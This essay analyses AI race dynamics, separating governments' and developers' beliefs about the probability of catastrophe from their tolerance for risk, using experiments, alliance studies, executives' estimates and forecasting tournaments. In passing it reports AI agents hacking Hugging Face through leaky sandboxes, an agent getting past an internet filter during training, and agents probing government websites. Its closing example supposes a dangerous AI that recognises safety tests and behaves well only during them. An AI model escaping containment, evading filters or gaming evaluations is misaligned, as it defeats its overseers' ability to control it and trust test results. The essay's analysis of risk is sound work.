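*R* is how risky the investment seems to a person, and *b* is how much the person dislikes each unit of perceived risk. Suppose two people both value an investment at $500 before allowing for risk. One rates its risk at 50 and deducts $6 a point, so she will pay $200. The other will pay $320, either because he rates the risk at 30 and deducts the same $6 a point, or because he rates it at 50 and deducts $3.60 a point.

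Weber and Hsee recruited 86 students in the United States, 85 in China, 81 in Poland and 31 in Germany. The students imagined that they had $20,000 of their own to invest and considered twelve investments twice, first giving the most they would pay for each and then rating its riskiness from 0 to 100. Each investment had three possible outcomes with stated probabilities. For example, one investment offered a 79 percent chance of gaining $3,500, a 20 percent chance of losing $5,300 and a 1 percent chance of losing $16,000. The researchers adjusted the sums for living costs in China and Poland.

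The Chinese students offered $487 on average, the Poles $352 and the Americans $320. The investments had an average expected value of $682, so all three groups were risk-averse in the economists' sense, the Chinese least. But the Chinese also saw less risk, rating it 41.9 on average, against 46.8 for the Poles, 47.4 for the Germans and 52.2 for the Americans.

To separate the two explanations, Weber and Hsee estimated how each student's prices varied with that student's own risk ratings. In every country, most students paid less for investments they considered riskier: 76 percent of the Americans, 71 percent of the Germans, 70 percent of the Poles and 67 percent of the Chinese. These proportions did not differ significantly. On average, expected value and perceived risk together explained 38 percent of the variation in a student's prices, compared with 28 percent for expected value and variance,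 a standard measure of how spread out the outcomes are. Weber and Hsee concluded that the countries differed mainly in how they perceived risk, rather than in their attitude to perceived risk.

The evidence for similar attitudes is weaker than the evidence for different perceptions. The proportions show only whether students disliked perceived risk, not how strongly. The average coefficient, which measures that strength, was −1.59 for the American students and −0.66 for the Chinese students, a large gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The students also named a price before rating the risk, so some may have called an investment safe because they had just offered a lot for it.

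"Perceived risk" in this study also differs from *p*. Weber and Hsee printed every probability on the questionnaire, so the students could disagree about riskiness while agreeing on the probabilities. Weber and Hsee explained the pattern by saying that Chinese families would help a relative who lost money, which makes a loss less damaging. In the basic decision, such help would raise *u*(*C*) and therefore the tolerance threshold, but would not change *p*. So a difference that Weber and Hsee attribute to perception could count here as a difference in severity.

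Even so, the study illustrates how easily outsiders confuse differences in belief with differences in attitude. Weber and Hsee cite research finding that entrepreneurs, who have a reputation for enjoying risk, differed from other managers mainly in being too optimistic about their chances. Chicago Booth's *The Stalemate at the Core of Many Unresolved Disputes* reports that when Hsee and Weber asked people to predict risk preferences in another country, those who tried to allow for cultural differences did so incorrectly.

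None of this shows whether the Chinese or American government is more willing to gamble on AI. The students were in their early twenties and were pricing imaginary investments in the 1990s. Bontempo, Bottom and Weber (1997), in *Cross-cultural differences in risk perception*, found that Taiwanese security analysts judged the riskiness of lotteries much as students did, which offers some reassurance about using students. But the analysts were also judging financial gambles, and they may not judge risk as heads of government do. Weber and Hsee call it a "gross oversimplification" to treat differences between such samples as differences between Americans and Chinese in general.

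### An AI race with stated odds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants as companies racing for technological supremacy and told them the odds. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

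A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum would face a 30 percent risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

To measure attitude to risk, the experiment had each participant pick one of six coin-toss gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The instructions gave the odds of a setback, so mistaken beliefs about the danger should have had little effect on participants' choices in the race. If attitude to risk explains who races, the experiment therefore had a good chance of detecting it.

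The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, or published before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent maximum, and the choice of gamble to predict unsafe play. In the main sample of 338 people, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time under both maximums. Those who had picked riskier gambles were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The result shows how poorly a crude measure, one choice among six gambles for small sums, can predict conduct in a race, but it doesn't show that attitudes to risk are irrelevant.

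The design may explain part of the first null result. Against an opponent who always played Safe, a player needed only one Unsafe move to win. In a nine-round race, that move carried only a 10 percent risk even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, so the maximum was often far above the risk a player needed to take.

Participants chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time, when the maximum was 10 percent. But the researchers added this treatment later, after people had behaved differently from what the original model predicted. Also, 69 percent of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the treatment with a 60 percent maximum. The treatments no longer differed significantly once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

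The opponent's last move did predict unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. If a player had just played Safe, was about level in the race and would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised that chance to about 65 percent. This analysis was exploratory. In the preregistered statistical model, the effect was less than half as large on the scale both models use, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p-value 0.057). The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still, because players who were behind chose Unsafe significantly more often in only some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these associations do not establish cause, because both players' moves depend on everything that has happened between them.

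Players were told the odds of a setback, so if an opponent's Unsafe move did influence them, it wasn't by giving them new information about that risk. The move may have changed what they expected the opponent to do next, which is the belief that drives a state to race in the RAND example. It may also have provoked retaliation or made them want to catch up. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers asked about expectations only in an open question after the race.

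Above all, a setback in the experiment took away only the winner's earnings, whereas a catastrophe in the models of an AI race ruins every state. A participant who copied an unsafe opponent increased their own risk, but a cautious state in Polborn's model can loosen its restrictions to match its rival's without making a shared catastrophe any more likely. A shared risk might therefore produce even more matching than the experiment did. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 might refuse to gamble with a stranger's. The experiment does not show which effect would be stronger.

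### Reading risk attitudes from alliances

Political scientists have also tried to infer attitudes from what states have done. O'Neill describes studies that call Britain and France risk-acceptant for intervening at Suez in 1956 and US President Dwight Eisenhower cautious for staying out. But the three governments may simply have expected different results. O'Neill also notices that most of the actions this literature counts as risky are ones leaders later regretted. Judging by results in this way confuses bad luck with a taste for risk. For example, an analyst is likely to cite John F. Kennedy's support for the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, but not his successful blockade of the island the next year.

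The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the Bueno de Mesquita who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*) developed a more systematic measure, based on alliances. His book *The War Trap* presented an expected-utility theory of war. Wagner (1984), in *War and Expected-Utility Theory*, objected that the theory did not follow from its assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita (1985), in *The War Trap Revisited*, revised the theory to correct several deficiencies and include attitudes to risk.

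The measure assumes that a state chooses its alliances knowing how exposed to attack they leave it. As O'Neill explains, the analyst first calculates the state's insecurity by adding up what every other state could expect to gain from attacking it. The analyst then compares that total with the lowest and highest totals that the state could have produced by choosing differently. The closer a state is to the lowest, the more risk-averse it counts as. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

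$$\frac{I_{\max}-I}{I_{\max}-I_{\min}}.$$

If a state's insecurity could range from 2 to 10 and its actual alliances put it at 4, its score is 6/8, or 0.75, which makes it fairly risk-averse.

To calculate *I*, the analyst has to estimate how likely each attacker is to win and how much it would gain. The analyst uses data on national capabilities as a proxy for the chance of winning, and the similarity of states' alliances as a proxy for how far their interests agree, then treats the state as if it believed these estimates. Suppose a government chooses what it believes is the safest set of alliances but has badly misjudged its neighbours, so that the analyst puts its insecurity at 8. The government's score falls to 0.25, and the analyst would record its mistaken belief as a taste for risk.

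Even a state with accurate beliefs may get a misleading risk score. O'Neill points out that a state's preferred policy may happen to be safe, in which case it scores as cautious without having given up anything for safety. Alliances also serve other purposes. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* explains their structure partly by states' efforts to guard against abandonment by their allies. A state that spreads its commitments for that reason is acting on a belief about its allies' reliability, which the risk score does not measure.

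Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, applied the indicator to countries involved in Europe between 1816 and 1992. They found that democracies were more risk-averse than other states, whatever their strategic position, and that states moving from autocracy to democracy were more willing to take risks than states with settled governments. These patterns may reflect differences in belief rather than in attitudes to risk. Democracies might be better at recognising which alliances are dangerous, and governments in transition might be worse at it.

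A similar indicator for AI would score each state by how close its policy came to the safest one available, so somebody would have to estimate how dangerous each policy was. An analyst who agreed with State B that the risk is 20 percent would call State A reckless for racing, even though A believes the risk is 2 percent and would stop if it thought the risk was above 5 percent.

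## What governments and AI developers have said and done

Several leading AI developers have said in public how likely they think disaster is. Their beliefs therefore require less guesswork than those of governments do when analysts score alliances.

### Estimates from the people building AI

Everyone in the table runs or works for a company that develops advanced AI.

| Person | Date | Event | Stated chance |
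|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 or earlier | Something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, head of a safety team at Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| Lila Ibrahim, executive at Google DeepMind | August 2026 | AI causes human extinction | "Not zero" |
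| Yann LeCun, now building AMI Labs | October 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | Not worried "at all" |

Their estimates run from roughly zero to 25 percent, but they do not all describe the same event. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Amodei's range, which includes disasters that many people would survive. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) gives Hubinger's figure, which covers only the death of everyone within the next decade. Someone who put extinction at 5 percent and lesser catastrophes at 15 percent could honestly answer 5 or 20 percent, depending on the question. Fortune (2026) describes Ibrahim as cautious about giving any exact percentage.

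These figures also don't measure *p*, because they aren't conditional on a race. They average over everything the world might do, including slowing down. Amodei made a similar point on CNN in September 2026, when he declined to give a new number. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* quotes him as saying that a 10 percent chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice", but that the danger is very low if the industry takes the right path and higher if it takes the wrong one.

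Suppose two people both put the overall risk of AI catastrophe at 10 percent, and the risk if developers coordinate at 2 percent. If one of them thinks coordination has a 75 percent chance, that person must put the risk from an uncoordinated race at 34 percent. If the other thinks it has a 25 percent chance, that person must put the risk from a race at about 13 percent. The person who thinks coordination is more likely also thinks a race is more dangerous, but this can't be seen from their overall estimates.

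Amodei added that if his side went too slowly, the wrong people would end up in charge of AI, and the probability of things going wrong would again be very high. In the basic decision, a rival's safe victory makes restraint less valuable but does not change *p*. Amodei counts such a victory towards the probability of things going wrong, so his estimate could stay high even if he became certain that nobody would lose control of AI.

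Amodei has also called for restraint, saying "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Yet in January his *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) had described humanity's passage through this stage as "both turbulent and inevitable". Someone who thinks others will build the technology anyway can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop alone.

### Musk, LeCun and a resignation

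Musk's current estimate of the risk is uncertain. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reports his old range of 10% to 20%, but second-hand, from Senator Ted Cruz. When The Economist's editor put that range to Musk in July 2026, he said only that the risk was "not zero". When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. A summary published with the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), nonetheless attributes the range to him.

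Musk also said that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, and that the most likely outcome was still an "age of amazing abundance". So he seems to expect something close to loss of control without expecting catastrophe. An official who asked him only about the chance of losing control would misjudge how much danger he sees.

The interview also gives some evidence of his tolerance for risk. He said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". A button that stopped everyone would remove the worry that a rival might carry on, so the remark suggests that the risk he expects is below the level at which he would want to stop. The reason he gave is weak, because abundance could be the most likely outcome even if extinction had a 40 percent chance.

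The editor then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of killing him. This is nearly a question about known odds. In the transcript, which mislabels some speakers, his reply is "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." He may have meant that he would fly, or he may only have been acknowledging her point.

Some of Musk's reasons for building AI don't depend on any estimate of the risk. He was raising billions for xAI when he gave the 10% to 20% range in 2024, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (2024). In June 2025 he said that AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Hetzner's *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (2025) reports that he wants to be there to see it even if it turns out badly. The Economist's *Elon Musk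 gives future-gazing vision for humanity* notes that his decision to look on the bright side also suits his business.

LeCun sees almost no danger of extinction, so his decision to found an AI company reveals little about his tolerance for risk, just as Bethe's work on the bomb revealed little about Bethe's. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026, LeCun told Forlini (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026) that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

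People who agree the danger is serious don't all act alike. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly supported Coxon's warning but kept his job. He may think the danger would be greater if he left, so his staying doesn't show that he is more tolerant of risk than Coxon. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

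A few prominent figures seem to disagree with the others about how bad a catastrophe would be. *Making Sense of the Death Race* recounts a quarrel in which Musk warned that machines would destroy humanity and Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. The basic decision assumes that catastrophe is the worst outcome. For anyone who preferred being replaced by machines to a world that held back, the formula for *p*\* would give a threshold above 100 percent, so evidence of danger would never be a reason to stop.

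The essay compares Amodei's range with the standards of bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. By that standard, he tolerates an extraordinary risk. But the essay also suggests that many AI executives don't quite believe the numbers they give. If so, their work shows no unusual tolerance for risk, because they don't really expect the disaster. The essay's main evidence that they doubt the numbers is how calmly they talk about extinction, but people who believed the numbers and had grown used to them might sound just as calm.

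### What the two governments have claimed

American and Chinese officials make claims about how likely disaster is, how much risk is acceptable and how bad it would be to lose the race, often in the same speech. Neither government has published a figure like Amodei's.

Chinese documents are more explicit about what could go wrong. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, lists the possibility that AI will one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. These documents show that Chinese officials take the possibility seriously enough to write it down, but the documents give no probability for it, and a list of risks can include remote ones.

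The nearest American equivalent is America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. It describes the inner workings of leading AI systems as poorly understood and recommends research into controlling them, again without estimating the chance of failure. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump called AI almost entirely positive, with some negative aspects that need careful handling, according to a translated quotation in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. This could mean that disaster is unlikely or that any harm would be small compared with the gains, so the remark combines probability and severity, much like the single cost *c* in the RAND model.

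Xi Jinping's remarks at the same summit come closer to a statement of acceptable risk. He told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), quoting China's state news agency. Taken literally, this allows no risk, like the passage in Compton's memoir. But Chinese companies continue to develop advanced AI, so Xi was more likely stating an aim, and perhaps a belief that control is achievable. The statement also required little of him, since the quoted words include no offer to slow those companies down.

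American officials talk more about the harm of losing the race. The AI Action Plan is subtitled *Winning the Race*. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump said after meeting Xi in Washington in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This explanation concerns the winner's advantage and doesn't show whether Trump thought catastrophe impossible or fairly likely.

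American export controls are similarly hard to interpret. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the administration announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Such rules help the United States stay ahead, but they would also appeal to a government that cared little about winning and thought Chinese developers were more likely than American ones to lose control of their AI.

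### From the September dialogue to Shenzhen

At the Washington meeting, the American and Chinese governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither announcement states how large the risks are or what either government would give up to reduce them.

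Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to keep "human judgment firmly in command". After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This restricts what armed forces may delegate to machines but doesn't limit the development of more capable AI, so a government could accept it whatever it believed about the risk of that development. Veja reported on the day of the meeting that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

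### A developer pauses

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it would pause training, testing and some uses of its most capable models, and resume only when it was confident that it had further safeguards. The pause could reflect at least three combinations of belief and attitude to risk. In one of them, OpenAI's estimate of the probability of catastrophe has risen above its threshold for pausing.

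OpenAI may have paused to prevent smaller harms while believing that catastrophe was very unlikely. Its agents had already broken into other people's systems, and Bessent had publicly called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Even a company that shared LeCun's view would have good reason to fix a sandbox that its agents could escape.

Or OpenAI may have thought the danger high, been willing to accept it for the sake of winning, and still paused because a pause sacrificed little. Suppose a month's delay reduces the value of a safe win by 1 percent, and catastrophe has a value of zero. If new safeguards would remove a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile even for a developer prepared to run a 20 percent risk over the race as a whole. A temporary pause is a choice between winning now and probably winning slightly later, so it is little evidence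 of whether the developer would give up winning altogether.

Accounts of what triggered the pause also differ. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to an agent that got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both kinds of incident are evidence about whether developers can control their agents, but probing government websites also creates legal and political trouble, which could make a company pause without changing its beliefs about catastrophe.

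### A government refuses

In his APEC speech, Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At least four combinations of belief about AI catastrophe and attitude to risk would lead a government to this position, and what American officials have said or done gives some support to each.

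| Belief and attitude | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe is very unlikely, so limits would cost more than they save, even for a cautious government | Trump's description of AI as almost entirely positive |
| Catastrophe is fairly likely, but falling behind would be bad enough to justify the risk | His wish to preserve American leadership |
| Catastrophe is fairly likely and mutual restraint would be better than racing, but China would not keep to the limits | Bessent's warning to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences |
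| The danger deserves attention, but a global regulator is the wrong way to deal with it | The bilateral incident channel and the agreement on military decisions |

The last row doesn't require any particular estimate of *p* or threshold. Trump was also rejecting global regulation in general, not a specific treaty with stated limits and inspections. Observers could learn more from a refusal of specific terms, because they could work out what accepting those terms would have meant giving up.

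### Whether a government has an estimate

Neither government has published an agreed estimate of the probability of catastrophe or a limit on the risk it will accept. It is unknown whether either has such a figure in secret.

American officials disagree with one another. Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the extinction warning as a doom loop, while Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the Commerce Department's AI centre, said that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Officials also disagree about the race itself. Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict exports of certain chips to China. Chinese leaders may also disagree among themselves, but this is harder to see from outside.

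When factions disagree, the government as a whole may have no consistent pair of numbers. Suppose three equally powerful factions have the same figures as States A, B and D, and decide by majority vote.

| Faction | Catastrophe probability | Tolerance threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 2% | 5% | Race |
| Hawks | 20% | 60% | Race |
| Safety officials | 20% | 5% | Hold back |

The government votes two to one to race. Yet two of the three factions put the risk at 20 percent, and two of the three would accept no more than 5 percent, so a government that adopted the majority view on each number would hold back. Philosophers call this kind of conflict a discursive dilemma. The government has no single belief that an observer could infer from its decision. If new evidence persuaded the sceptics that the risk was 20 percent, the vote would go the other way, although the majority's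 estimate would still be 20 percent.

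## Whether evidence changes beliefs but not preferences

A study that alarmed the sceptics in the divided government would not sway the hawks, who already put the risk at 20 percent and vote to race anyway. Cases like theirs suggest a general rule, that research can change what a state believes about AI but not how much risk it will accept. The argument for the rule has two premises and a conclusion:

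1. Evidence gives people reasons to change their minds about what is true.
2. A basic preference is neither true nor false.
3. So evidence can change *p*, but not the attitude to risk behind *p*\*.

A preference is basic if it doesn't depend on a further belief. A state that wants computer chips because it believes they strengthen its army would stop wanting them if it learned that they didn't. Its wish to survive doesn't depend on a belief in this way. The philosopher David Hume drew an extreme conclusion from the second premise in 1739, when he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

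Some philosophers think Hume was wrong. Derek Parfit imagined a man who would choose agony on any future Tuesday over mild pain on another day, merely because it was a Tuesday, and argued that such a preference is irrational in itself. But even if Parfit is right, correcting the man would take philosophical argument, not measurements of pain. Similarly, measurements of AI systems wouldn't correct a reckless government's attitude to risk.

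### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before it}.$$

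The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model has copied itself to outside computers, and that such a report is three times as probable if racing would end in catastrophe as if it would be safe. State A starts with odds of catastrophe of 2:98. Tripling these gives 6:98, a probability of 5.8 percent, so A passes its threshold of 5 percent and stops racing. State B's odds rise from 20:80 to 60:80, a probability of 43 percent. Its threshold is 60 percent, so it keeps racing, although its estimate has risen by 23 percentage points and A's by less than 4.

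| State | *p* before | *p* after a ratio of 3 | *p*\* | Ratio that would change its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (races) | 2% | 5.8% | 5% | Above 2.6 |
| B (races) | 20% | 43% | 60% | Above 6 |
| D (holds back) | 20% | 43% | 5% | Below 0.21 |
| E (holds back) | 2% | 5.8% | 1% | Below 0.49 |

The last column is the odds at a state's threshold divided by its present odds. B is harder to stop than A, but evidence that multiplied B's odds by more than 6 would be enough, so evidence can still stop a state with a high tolerance for risk.

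Reassuring evidence can start a race. If researchers found a method of control, and this finding seemed five times as probable in a safe world as in a dangerous one, the ratio would be 0.2, and State D's estimate would fall from 20 to 4.8 percent. D would then race, even though its attitude to risk had not changed. D had always been willing to accept a risk this low, but if the research was flawed, it would be taking a higher risk that it would have refused.

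Sharing evidence honestly can also move both states' estimates in the same direction, beyond what either believed before sharing. Suppose A and B each began at about 1.5 percent, then collected separate evidence with likelihood ratios of 1.33 for A and 16.3 for B, which brought their estimates to 2 percent and 20 percent. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply, and together they support a risk of 25 percent. If both states accept that figure, A's preferences favor stopping and B's favor carrying on. A might still not stop, because B's decision to carry on could make restraint worth less to A. If the value of restraint to A fell below 0.75, A would race at a risk of 25 percent.

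### Forecasters who would not move

Bayes' rule describes how people should respond to evidence. In practice, people who disagree about AI have argued for months with little effect on each other's views. The fullest record of such a debate is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, held at the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023.

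The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of accurate prediction, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks they read, forecast and debated. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

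The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among sceptics. For a single person, the sceptics' shift would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Arguments made during the project may not have caused even these shifts. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

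Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the deadlock. Both groups also expected powerful AI, with a median forecast of about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected it by 2450. The groups were closer on the chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

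These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

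The participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find AI capable of dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average over its possible answers, it would narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A particular answer could still matter a great deal to an individual. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate that strength with a sceptic whose estimate is 1 percent and a question with a 20 percent chance of an alarming answer. The alarming answer would raise the estimate to 3.4 percent, and the other answer would lower it to 0.4 percent. The alarming answer has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which would be enough to stop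 State A. In their matching example for a concerned participant, a reassuring answer has a ratio of about a fifth, enough to start State D.

These are the participants' own predictions of how they would react. An earlier, larger tournament gives reason to doubt that people follow such predictions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. The researchers find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for confirmation when they no longer fear that events will prove them wrong.

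Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave only a 2.3 percent chance, and the more worried experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. But over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with forecasters' views of existential risk. A sceptic can accept having underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and still see no reason to expect extinction.

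The institute has since surveyed a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers 264 of them gave in the summer of 2025 with their answers about nine months later. They predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' mean rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Participants mostly kept their views after nine months of rapid progress, although the scale measures impact rather than danger.

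Experts do expect some facts to change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave AI a 2 percent chance of causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10 percent chance if it was rapid. In a memo on biological risk, the institute reports that the median expert's estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain capabilities. Recording these forecasts in advance at least lets others check later whether the forecasters changed their estimates as they said they would.

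People with less invested in the subject change their estimates more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience estimate at Harvard rose from 50 to 70 percent after a talk and a two-sided conversation. The question was about advanced AI "developed unimpeded", which is closer to *p* than most estimates are. The shift equals a likelihood ratio of 2.3, slightly too small to stop State A. People who already knew the topic changed their estimates less, as expected if they had already considered the same arguments. A good speaker can also persuade an audience without giving it better evidence, so a 20-point rise at one event may not last.

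Unfamiliarity may therefore explain some scepticism. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for this effect in a survey of 111 people who work on AI, mostly academic researchers. Their views clustered around seeing AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may be unable to control. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

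Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. The correlation could instead arise because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. He also gave each participant one of four short passages: three warnings about technology and, as a baseline, an ordinary news article. The warnings had no clear effect on opinion, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. About a tenth of those he invited had replied, and people who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

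This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. These results are consistent with the first premise, because it concerns what evidence gives people reason to believe. But the premise is much less reliable as a forecast of what will happen when two governments share their evidence.

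### Agreement about the evidence, disagreement about its meaning

Even perfect reasoners could fail to agree. Robert Aumann, the economist who asked about Mr Smith's bets, also proved that people who begin with identical beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule can't disagree if their conclusions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is problematic and honest estimates are hard to turn into common knowledge. Rival governments don't start with identical beliefs, and their conclusions aren't common knowledge.

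Enough shared evidence will bring different starting beliefs together if everyone agrees on what each result means. If they disagree about that, the same evidence can move their beliefs apart. Suppose two governments both start with a 20 percent estimate that an AI system is dangerous, watch it pass fifty separate safety tests, and apply Bayes' rule correctly. The first thinks that a safe system passes such a test 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one 50 percent, so after fifty passes it considers the danger negligible. The second agrees about safe systems but suspects that a dangerous one would recognise a test and behave safely during it, passing 99 percent of the time. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of danger, and fifty passes raise the second government's estimate to 97 percent.

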